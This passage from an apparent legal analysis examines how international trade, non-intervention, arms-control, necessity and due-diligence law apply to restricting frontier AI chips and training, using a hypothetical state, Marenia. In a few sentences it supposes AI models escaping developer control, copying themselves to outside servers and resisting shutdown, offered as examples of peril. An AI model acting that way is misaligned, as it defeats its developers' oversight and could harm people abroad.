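Customary law forbids a state to coerce another on matters that the other may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration includes economic coercion in this ban. Nicaragua argued that the United States had broken the rule by ending aid, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposing a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice could not regard these measures as a breach of it.

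If all that pressure was not unlawful intervention, a simple refusal to sell chips can hardly be. Marenia would have a better argument if a supplier used chips to dictate an unrelated policy, such as how Marenia voted at the UN. Even then, it would have to distinguish the Nicaragua ruling, and governments remain divided over when economic pressure becomes unlawful. (Whether such pressure would invalidate a treaty is a separate matter.)

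### Trade law and its security exception

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have given up some of the freedom described in paragraph 276. Article I of their main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), requires a member that grants an advantage to goods bound for one country to grant it to like goods bound for every member. Article XI generally forbids export bans and quotas, including restrictive licensing. An export control that requires licences for some members and not others therefore appears to breach both articles.

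Precedent is less helpful to a complainant. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe, and lost by 17 votes to 1. Jaffe (2026) writes in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* that the governments avoided the Article I claim and went straight to the security exception. He finds no later ruling on whether security-based export controls breach Article I. Complainants have had more success with Article XI, which the United States, the European Union and Japan relied on when they successfully challenged Chinese export limits on rare earths.

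The security exception, Article XXI, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in three situations:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or to other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment.
- The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A separate paragraph covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council order would remove most of the trade-law problem.

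For seventy years it was unclear whether a panel could review a government's use of the exception. When Ukraine challenged restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, Russia argued that a panel could not. In 2019 the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* decided that panels must judge for themselves whether there is a war or emergency. If there is, the government has wide discretion over what its security requires, but it must act in good faith and the measure must plausibly serve the interest the government cites. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

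A government can still fail the plausibility test. As Jaffe recounts, a 2020 panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, and excused measures that kept Qataris from enforcing their rights in Saudi courts. But it found no plausible link between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster pirating Qatari television.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The panels rejected the United States' argument that only it could judge its security needs, and found that the global glut of metal it cited was not a war or an emergency in international relations. Kim (2025) reads WTO panels as limiting this part of the security exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. That seems too strict, since the 2019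 panel also mentioned "heightened tension or crisis".

The exception suits arguments about military rivalry better than arguments about AI safety. A model that might escape its developers' control is dangerous, but that alone does not create an emergency between states. A government worried mainly about safety might do better to rely on Article XX of the GATT, which allows measures necessary to protect human life. Article XX forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, so an agreement like Belfield's, with safeguards that any buyer can meet, would be easier to defend than a fixed list of approved countries.

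### China's complaint about chips

China filed a WTO complaint against American chip controls in December 2022 and has expanded it several times, most recently in January 2025. It argues that the controls breach Articles I and XI and are really meant to preserve American technological "leadership". The United States replied that national security is a political matter "not susceptible to review". The case had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote in 2026. He considers the merits surprisingly evenly balanced.

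The exception's military-supplies clause would best support US restrictions on chips going to China's armed forces or their contractors. It would be a less convincing basis for restricting chips going to an ordinary cloud company, unless almost any advanced technology counts as a military supply. Czechoslovakia objected to such a broad reading in 1949, warning that practically everything could add to a country's "war potential".

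China could also point to American inconsistency. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The United States could fairly answer that a government can relax controls on older chips without conceding that newer ones are harmless.

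### The new controls of 2026

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The data centre's operator may also need a licence if it starts providing such computing power later. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, so Marenia could reach it by renting 4 per cent of its 20,000 chips to such companies.

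The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the United States considers likely routes for diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Malaysia could argue under Article I that chips bound for its territory face a burden that chips bound for Germany do not. The United States would probably cite its rivalry with China as the emergency, and the text of Article XXI does not require the emergency to involve the buyer. The United States would still have to show a plausible link between the licence requirement and that rivalry, and evidence of smuggling through Malaysia would matter a great deal.

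Marenia might object that the United States has no authority over chips that already belong to Marenian companies. The European Community protested similarly in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The United States withdrew those controls within months, but it has continued to regulate goods abroad because they use American technology. It needs Marenia's permission to send officials into the country's data centres, but it can refuse future sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats come closer to coercive intervention than refusing sales does, though Marenia would probably still lose given the Nicaragua ruling.

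China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to its export list, 23 of them in AI, banning some exports and restricting others. The bans would cover, for example, the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft covers models deployed overseas, but customers abroad could still use Chinese models through an online interface (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

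Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that the Chinese draft is not directed at any particular country. An Article I claim would therefore be weak unless officials favoured some destinations when granting licences. A ban could still breach Article XI, but that article covers goods, and it is unsettled whether a model sent over the internet counts as one. Marenia could not easily rely on the WTO's services agreement instead, because that agreement's equal-treatment rule mainly protects foreign companies that sell services, and Marenia wants to buy one.

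### Where Marenia could sue

If Marenia is a WTO member, its best claim against the United States is under Articles I and XI. The United States could delay a panel but not prevent one. On 24 November 2026, it objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026), but under WTO rules it cannot block a second request alone.

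A ruling would be hard to enforce because the losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks appointments. At the same November meeting, the United States blocked a proposal from 132 WTO members to start filling the vacancies, for the 102nd time. An appeal "into the void" leaves the panel's report without legal effect. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, explains that it also protects the loser from trade retaliation, which the WTO authorises only after the appeals process ends. The United States appealed the 2022 steel rulings in this way.

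Marenia could take a WTO case further against China or the Netherlands. China and the European Union belong to an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitration. If Marenia joined it too, neither could block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States has not joined. Taiwan is a WTO member but cannot appear before the ICJ.

The ICJ would be the natural place for a claim about intervention or an old friendship treaty, but not every supplier has accepted its jurisdiction. The Netherlands and Japan have accepted it in advance, with conditions. The United States withdrew its general acceptance during the Nicaragua case, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it in general terms. Marenia can more easily challenge the November rule by sending its objections to the Commerce Department before public comments close on 19 January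 2027.

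## How do arms-control treaties without privileged states work?

An equal cap, unlike supplier denial or a licensed-developer treaty, would bind the leading developers too. Its two main precedents are the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which each apply the same prohibition to every party. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and the United States and Russia have destroyed their declared arsenals under it. The CTBT has never entered into force.

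### Destroying the stockpiles

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids every party to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Each party must also destroy the weapons it has and destroy or convert the plants that made them.

Many poisons have civilian uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the Convention therefore defines a weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The second condition prevents a government from justifying a stockpile of 500 tonnes of nerve agent as research. For the most dangerous agents, such as sarin,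 no party may hold more than one tonne in total, even for permitted purposes, and the limit is the same for China as for Malta.

A new party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its stockpiles and production plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declaration and watch the destruction. The original possessors had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of the convention's entry into force in April 1997, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. They could ask for up to five more years.

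WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) puts declared chemical weapons stockpiles at 72,304 tonnes as of 31 August 2025. Eight states declared stockpiles, and the United States and Russia held more than nine tenths of the total. Both missed the extended destruction deadline of April 2012, and the other parties let them continue destroying their weapons under closer reporting. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky processed the last sarin rocket, according to the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention.

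These figures cover only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's vote. The United States and Russia kept theirs despite missing their destruction deadlines, though using sarin is a far graver breach than destroying it late.

By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties. Israel had signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel stays outside the NPT. It sees a ban on chemical weapons as one-sided if its neighbour keeps nuclear ones, so the Convention's equal rules have not settled its complaint about the NPT.

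### Inspections and Council seats

OPCW inspectors routinely visit civilian plants that handle listed chemicals, and some other large plants, so the countries with the biggest chemical industries receive many of the visits.

A party that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on that party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it can shroud unrelated equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within twelve hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

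No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a great power. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. The Convention contains no such exception, and a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty.

The rules for Council membership treat states less equally than the ban does. Under *Article VIII* of the Convention, 16 of the 41 seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. These states get five of the western group's ten seats and three of Africa's nine. Germany can therefore expect to sit on the Council far more often than Malawi. But each member has one vote, no member has a veto and no seat is permanent. In November 2023 Russia lost its place when the other parties elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania instead.

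### The test ban

Under Article I of the CTBT, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

The treaty's monitoring system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. The stations detect shaking in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. By July 2026, 307 of the 337 facilities had been certified. Every signatory can receive the data, so a poor country can check a great power's accusation for itself.

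Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives all parties an equal right of verification and an equal duty to accept it, whatever their technical or financial means. It also lets them use intelligence they gather themselves, which helps a country with spy satellites much more than one without. At least a third of each region's seats, about 20 in all, on the treaty's future 51-member council would go to states with relevant nuclear capabilities. Another seat in each region would go to the state that had waited longest, with ties broken alphabetically.

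The monitoring system can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a smaller nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it. China called the charge groundless. According to statements collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), the system recorded two very small tremors, but its operators could not tell what caused them. The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR could not confirm or refute the accusation. Once in force, the treaty would allow an on-site inspection in such a case if 30 council members voted for it.

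### The forty-four states

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force. Once the sixty-fifth had ratified, it was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States joined. The US Senate approved it five days before that date. If the United States had stayed out, it would have had no seat on the first Executive Council, and its companies would have faced limits on trade in listed chemicals.

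The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in its Annex 2 ratify it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule protects each nuclear-armed state from being bound while a rival is not, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty's entry into force, a power other states lack.

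Nine of the 44 are missing, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023.

Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified the treaty and not withdrawn their ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia gave the US failure to ratify as its reason for withdrawing its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

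Russia remains a signatory, which still has legal consequences. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A nuclear test would very probably do so. The United States and China are in the same position, but India, Pakistan and North Korea owe no such duty because they never signed. (Security Council resolutions separately forbid North Korea to test.)

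Tonga's ratification of the CTBT in July 2026 brought the number of ratifications to 179, with 188 signatories, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). No state except North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear test since 1998. But in October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. As of September 2026 his administration had taken no steps towards an explosive test but was probably still exploring the option, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

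### Equal bans and old advantages

India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the UN General Assembly in 1996 that India would never sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which she called "this unequal Treaty". India objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories. India conducted nuclear tests two years later.

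The objection has a factual basis. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, more than half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association. American scientists can check a computer model of a warhead against data from those tests. A country that has never tested could probably build a simple fission bomb, since the United States dropped the Hiroshima design without a full test, but it would have a much harder time trusting an advanced thermonuclear one. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that France and China strained the negotiations by announcing that they needed to finish a last series of tests. Both countries then stopped testing and signed the treaty.

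The CTBT's defenders can reply that it gives no state a legal privilege. Once in force, the treaty would make an American test as unlawful as a Pakistani one, and any party could request an inspection in Nevada. Article II of the NPT, by contrast, does not bind the United States. The test ban also doesn't protect any state's lead, because other states may lawfully narrow the gap with better computers and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction.

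This reply succeeds on the formal reading of sovereign equality, but it does not fully answer India on the substantive reading, because data from past nuclear tests will remain useful for decades. But states almost never start from the same position, so a rule against bans that preserve an advantage would allow very few bans. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention favoured countries with strong conventional forces or nuclear weapons over those that saw poison gas as a cheap deterrent.

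### Why powerful states accepted equality

During the chemical weapons talks in 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union keep stockpiles 2 per cent the size of the American one until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. This would have let the two superpowers legally keep weapons that other members could not, at least for a time. Bush dropped the idea in May 1991 and promised to destroy the entire American stockpile.

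The low military value of chemical weapons made it much easier to ban them for every state. Congress had already ordered the US army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing stockpile, and the United States had nuclear and conventional forces to deter an attack. Verification was also easier because nerve agent can be measured and burned, and because the chemical industry helped to design inspections it could accept.

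Nuclear weapons have far more military value, so the United States was less willing to give up options. By 1996 it had a large store of test data and a programme for maintaining warheads without explosions, and the monitoring system could detect all but small tests. This was enough for President Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But the Senate rejected the treaty because opponents doubted that anyone could detect the smallest tests or that untested warheads would stay reliable.

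Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case. It has high military and commercial value, the leaders have an advantage to protect, and inspectors could monitor large data centres more easily than small ones. The United States and China might therefore accept a cap on new training while refusing to give up models they already have.

### One cap, two starting points

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP for both Marenia and a leading state. The leader already has a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and Marenia has none. Suppose also that methods keep improving threefold a year and that both countries learn them at the same time. If a run at the cap with the methods available at signing counts as one unit, the leader's old model is worth 1,000 units.

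| Years after signing | Leader's best model | Marenia's best possible model | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9 | 111 to 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 81 | 12 to 1 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 729 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 2,187 | none |

Marenia catches up after about 6.3 years. If it learned each method two years late, then once the old model had become obsolete, it would only ever be able to train a ninth of what the leader could. If the treaty also stopped research into better methods, the original gap would remain. Marenia might still prefer the cap, because without a treaty the leader could go on to 10²⁸ FLOP. Japan similarly gained from a naval limit that held back its larger rivals.

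The wording of the cap could widen the gap. If the cap applied to each training run separately, the leader could keep improving its old model with a series of runs just under the limit. The treaty should instead count all the compute ever used to train a model. The old model would then already be a thousand times over the cap, so nobody could lawfully train it further.

The treaty could go further and, following the chemical example, require the leader to delete the model. Deletion would give both countries the same starting point, but inspectors could not verify it as they verified the burning of sarin, because a copy fits on a few portable drives. A ban on running over-cap models in large data centres would be easier to check, since inspectors would already be visiting them, but it would not stop someone from running a hidden copy on a few chips.

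If the parties judged the old models safe enough to keep, they could give Marenia a treaty right to use them on the same terms as the leader's companies. This would fit Scher and colleagues' proposal, which already allows existing models. The parties would need to protect this right against a sudden cut-off, and Marenia would still have far fewer chips to run any models of its own.

Marenia could ask the drafters to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, but it should avoid that treaty's rule for entry into force, which required any 65 ratifications. Such a rule could bind Marenia while the United States and China trained freely. It should also avoid the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's rule, which requires ratification by 44 listed states and would let dozens of countries delay the treaty. The cap could instead start once the United States, China and any 30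 other states had ratified. Washington and Beijing could then prevent the cap from starting, but would have no right to exceed it afterwards.

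## Can necessity or precaution justify the restrictions?

An equal cap needs ratifications, which can take years. A government that expects dangerous AI sooner may want to break existing obligations, for example by stopping chip deliveries it owes under a treaty. It could plead necessity, which excuses a breach that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. It could also appeal to precaution, the principle that states should act against serious threats before the science is certain.

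Necessity would rarely succeed as a justification for restricting AI, and it never obliges another state to stop building a technology. Precaution is part of a broader duty to prevent cross-border harm. That duty plausibly covers the worst risks of frontier AI, and it would first bind the countries that host the leading developers.

### The five conditions

The International Law Commission completed its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Under Article 25, a state that pleads necessity must meet all of these conditions:

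- *Essential interest.* The state is protecting an essential interest, such as its people's safety or its natural environment.
- *Grave and imminent peril.* Evidence shows that the peril exists. A fear that it might exist is not enough.
- *Only way.* No other lawful measure would protect the interest, even a more expensive or less convenient one.
- *Other states' interests.* The breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
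- *No contribution.* The state did not itself contribute substantially to the situation.

The plea also fails if the broken obligation rules it out, as some rules on the conduct of war do.

Britain's response to an oil spill in 1967 is the kind of case that fits a plea of necessity. The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification, and no government protested. The danger was obvious and close, Britain had not caused it, and the bombs destroyed a ship that was already wrecked.

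Lawyers disagree about whether Article 25 reflects customary law. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, points out that the ICJ cited only the Commission's draft when it declared necessity customary in 1997, and that the Commission then cited the Court. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, finds a solid basis in custom and calls the plea a safety valve that lets the law bend instead of breaking. Sloane's criticism of the reasoning is fair, but international courts now apply the five conditions as custom, so a government that pleaded necessity over AI should expect to have to meet them.

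### Hungary and the Danube dams

The leading ruling is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which Hungary also made its unsuccessful argument about changed circumstances. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build the Nagymaros dam as part of a project on the Danube. It suspended its work on the dam in May 1989 and abandoned it in October.

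Hungary pleaded "ecological necessity". The system would have sent most of the river through a bypass canal, leaving a basic flow of only 50 cubic metres per second in the old main channel. Hungary feared that groundwater would fall and the flood plain's wildlife would die out. Below Nagymaros, it expected erosion to lower the riverbed and damage wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

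The Court readily accepted that these concerns involved an essential interest, but it held that uncertainty about the environmental effects, however serious, could not by itself establish a peril. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was finished. The dangers from the upstream reservoir also depended on operating rules that the two countries had not yet settled.

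The Court held that a long-term peril can count as imminent once a state establishes that the harm is certain and inevitable, "however far off it might be". A government could therefore act early against a slow disaster if it could prove the disaster was coming.

The threat to Budapest's water was more pressing, but Hungary had other ways to deal with it. It could have added gravel to the river below the dam or purified river water for the city. The Court accepted that purification would have cost more but held that this made no difference. Hungary had also helped to create the situation by asking for slower work in 1983 and faster work in February 1989, then suspending the work three months later.

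This standard is hard to meet for new technologies. If the only reliable evidence comes from operating a dam for five years, a state cannot invoke necessity to justify refusing to finish it. The Court answered partly that the two countries were still negotiating and might have revised the project. That answer is reasonable for a dam whose operators can change the flow of water, but much weaker for an accident that nobody can reverse.

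### Two rulings on Argentina's crisis

Argentina's economy collapsed in late 2001. The government had promised foreign investors that it would calculate gas tariffs in US dollars and adjust them for American inflation, but it stopped doing both. Two American companies, CMS and LG&E, brought claims under the same investment treaty at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body.

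The ICSID tribunal in *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. The Argentine Republic* (2005) rejected Argentina's plea of necessity. It found that the crisis was severe but fell short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that its own policies had contributed substantially to it. The tribunal awarded CMS $133.2 million, according to IISD, a research institute that follows investment disputes.

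In October 2006 the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. Unemployment had reached almost 25 per cent, nearly half the population lived in poverty, and dozens had died in riots. The tribunal relied mainly on the treaty's emergency clause and treated Article 25 as further support. Francisco Rezek, a former judge in the Danube case, sat on both tribunals.

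The two tribunals disagreed about most of what matters in a plea of necessity:

| Issue | CMS | LG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Only way | Argentina had other options, so the plea failed | A state may have several responses available and still be excused |
| Contribution | Argentina's policies had contributed substantially | The investors had not proved that Argentina contributed |
| Compensation | Due even if the plea had succeeded | Investors bore their losses during the emergency |

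*International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises*, an article comparing the awards, argues that the LG&E tribunal got the burden of proof wrong. A state that asks to be excused should normally have to show that it qualifies. The CMS tribunal also followed the words "only way" in Article 25 more closely.

The CMS award had a different flaw. The committee that reviewed it found in 2007 that the tribunal had treated the treaty's emergency clause and Article 25 as the same test. A measure covered by an emergency clause does not breach the treaty, whereas Article 25 matters only after a breach. The committee annulled a separate part of the award and left the damages in place.

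An AI treaty could therefore include an emergency clause that is easier to satisfy than Article 25. The licensed states might want to decide for themselves when an emergency exists, while Marenia would want an independent panel to decide. The ICSID tribunal in the CMS case held that states can decide for themselves only if the treaty expressly says so, as the trade-law security exception does.

### What a successful plea would change

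Suppose the Netherlands has promised by treaty to deliver chip-making machines to Marenia, then stops because it fears what Marenia will build. If its plea of necessity succeeds, the Netherlands is not responsible for the breach while the danger lasts. The treaty stays in force, the duty to deliver resumes when the danger ends, and the Netherlands may still have to compensate Marenia. Article 27 of the Commission's Articles does not settle whether compensation is due, and the two Argentine tribunals read it differently.

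Necessity excuses only the state that pleads it, so another state's plea would not change Marenia's obligations. A supplier that has made no promise to Marenia has no breach to excuse. Necessity also cannot justify a permanent ban on frontier AI in most countries, because the excuse lasts only as long as the emergency.

Under Article 26, nothing excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, so necessity cannot justify aggression against a country that refuses to stop training. The requirement that self-defence be necessary is a separate test. Imposing a new legal duty on Marenia without its agreement would still require a Security Council order.

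Marenia could plead necessity too. Suppose it had joined a licensed-developer treaty, and the licensed states cut off its access to their models during a cyberattack on its power grid. If training a forbidden model were the only way to stop the attack, Marenia might be excused for doing so, though a court would ask whether it could have bought help elsewhere.

### Is an AI catastrophe a grave and imminent peril?

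The Netherlands could easily show that human survival is an essential interest and that a threat to it is grave, but imminence would be much harder to show. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. AI has advanced greatly since then, but experts still disagree about the danger.

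A 10 per cent chance of extinction is an extraordinary risk, but it is far from certain and inevitable. Under the Danube ruling, a government that expected the danger only in ten years could not rely on it to excuse a breach now, because the Court required certainty for distant perils. If the danger is close, some uncertainty does not defeat a plea of necessity, provided the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

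The Netherlands would therefore have a stronger case with evidence about a particular project. Suppose Marenia planned to start a training run next week, and tests had shown a smaller version of the model copying itself to outside servers and resisting shutdown. The Netherlands could then argue that the risk itself was an established peril, even if disaster was far from certain. No court has decided how likely a catastrophe must be.

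The Netherlands would also have to show that no lesser measure would work. It could ask Marenia to admit inspectors, require security measures as a condition of delivery, or supply machines that cannot make the most advanced chips. If Marenia refused all of these, the Dutch case would be stronger. But stopping deliveries of new machines would do little about a run next week on chips Marenia already has, so the breach might not protect anyone in time.

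Marenia's own interests would count as well. Delaying a few machines would probably not impair an essential interest, but cutting off chips that run its hospitals might.

The United States would have particular trouble with the last condition. American companies have trained many of the most capable models, sold access to them worldwide and helped start the race that Marenia is trying to join. Marenia could argue that this contributed to the peril. The United States could answer that the peril came from Marenia's unsafe project, which no American company had built. That answer would be stronger if the United States had strictly controlled its own developers, and much weaker if Marenia was adapting an American model that its developer had released openly.

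### Precaution and the duty to prevent harm

The usual definition of precaution comes from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States should apply this approach "according to their capabilities". The Declaration is not binding, and the principle does not authorise one state to restrict another.

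Precaution has more legal force as part of a state's duty to prevent harm across its borders. The duty goes back to a 1941 arbitration over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged farmland in the United States. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

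States have a duty of due diligence to prevent significant cross-border harm, which means they must take reasonable care. Columbia Law School's climate law blog describes this as an obligation to act in a particular manner rather than to achieve a particular result. The care required rises with the danger, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention cover even activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm.

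This makes prevention very different from necessity. A training run with a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would kill ten million people abroad would cause 100,000 deaths on average, although 99 such runs in 100 would harm nobody. A state that wanted to break a treaty over such a run might fail to prove necessity. The state hosting the run would still have to take great care, because due diligence depends on both the probability and the size of the harm.

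### Deep-sea mining

In 2010 Nauru was sponsoring a company that wanted to explore the Pacific seabed for minerals, and it feared that it could not afford to pay for an accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates seabed mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsoring states must do.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in February 2011 that a state sponsoring a company's seabed mining must exercise due diligence over the company, and that precaution is part of that duty. A state would fail in its duty if it ignored plausible signs of risk because the science was incomplete. The Chamber also saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary international law.

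The Chamber then rejected the idea that poor countries generally owe less care than rich ones. If they did, companies from rich countries could register in poor ones to avoid strict rules, and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. But the Chamber accepted that some duties, including precaution, can depend on a state's capabilities. It also wanted developing countries to receive help with training so they could meet the common standard.

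The same reasoning would apply to data centres. If Marenia could allow riskier training runs because it was poorer than the United States, American companies might move their most dangerous work there. A common safety standard would prevent this, but it would not justify a list of licensed countries, because any state that met the standard could host a developer. The opinion is only an analogy, however, because it concerned a treaty about the international seabed, while data centres are on national territory.

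### The climate opinion

The most important recent statement on prevention is the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The court unanimously found that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties.

The required standard of care is "stringent", as the University of Auckland explains in an analysis of the opinion. States must cooperate, and because cumulative effects count, a state may have to act even if its contribution would be insignificant on its own. Each state's obligations depend partly on its means, but no state is exempt.

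Supporters of AI limits could similarly argue that hundreds of training runs by competing developers could add a great deal of danger, even though each run may add little. But the Court relied on decades of measurements and on scientific reports whose main findings governments had approved line by line. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about how likely a catastrophe is or which training runs would cause it. The Court could recognise a duty to investigate the danger without being able to set a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP.

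### Do environmental rules extend to AI?

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that the duty to prevent harm applies to AI in general. They point out that its early cases dealt with matters such as weapons and hostile propaganda, well before the environment became a global concern. They would apply it to robots that injure people abroad, disinformation campaigns and the theft of private data.

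The case for a duty to prevent harm is much stronger for physical harm than for other kinds. The Commission limited its articles on prevention to activities with physical consequences. Finland, France and the Netherlands accept a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but Britain and Israel have doubted that state practice has created a binding rule there. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care over AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

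The Commission also distinguished accidents from deliberate use. In its example, the articles cover the accidental explosion of a weapons stockpile but not the owner's possible decision to use the weapons in war. By analogy, the articles could cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control and shuts down a foreign power grid. A government's decision to use AI in an attack would come under other rules, including the ban on force.

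Timing is a more serious problem. According to Coco and Dias, a state breaches the duty only after the harm has happened and, under the no-harm rule, only if it has also failed to compensate the victim. A right to compensation would be worthless after human extinction. Even for smaller accidents, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the rules on compensation and responsibility for cross-border AI harm are underdeveloped.

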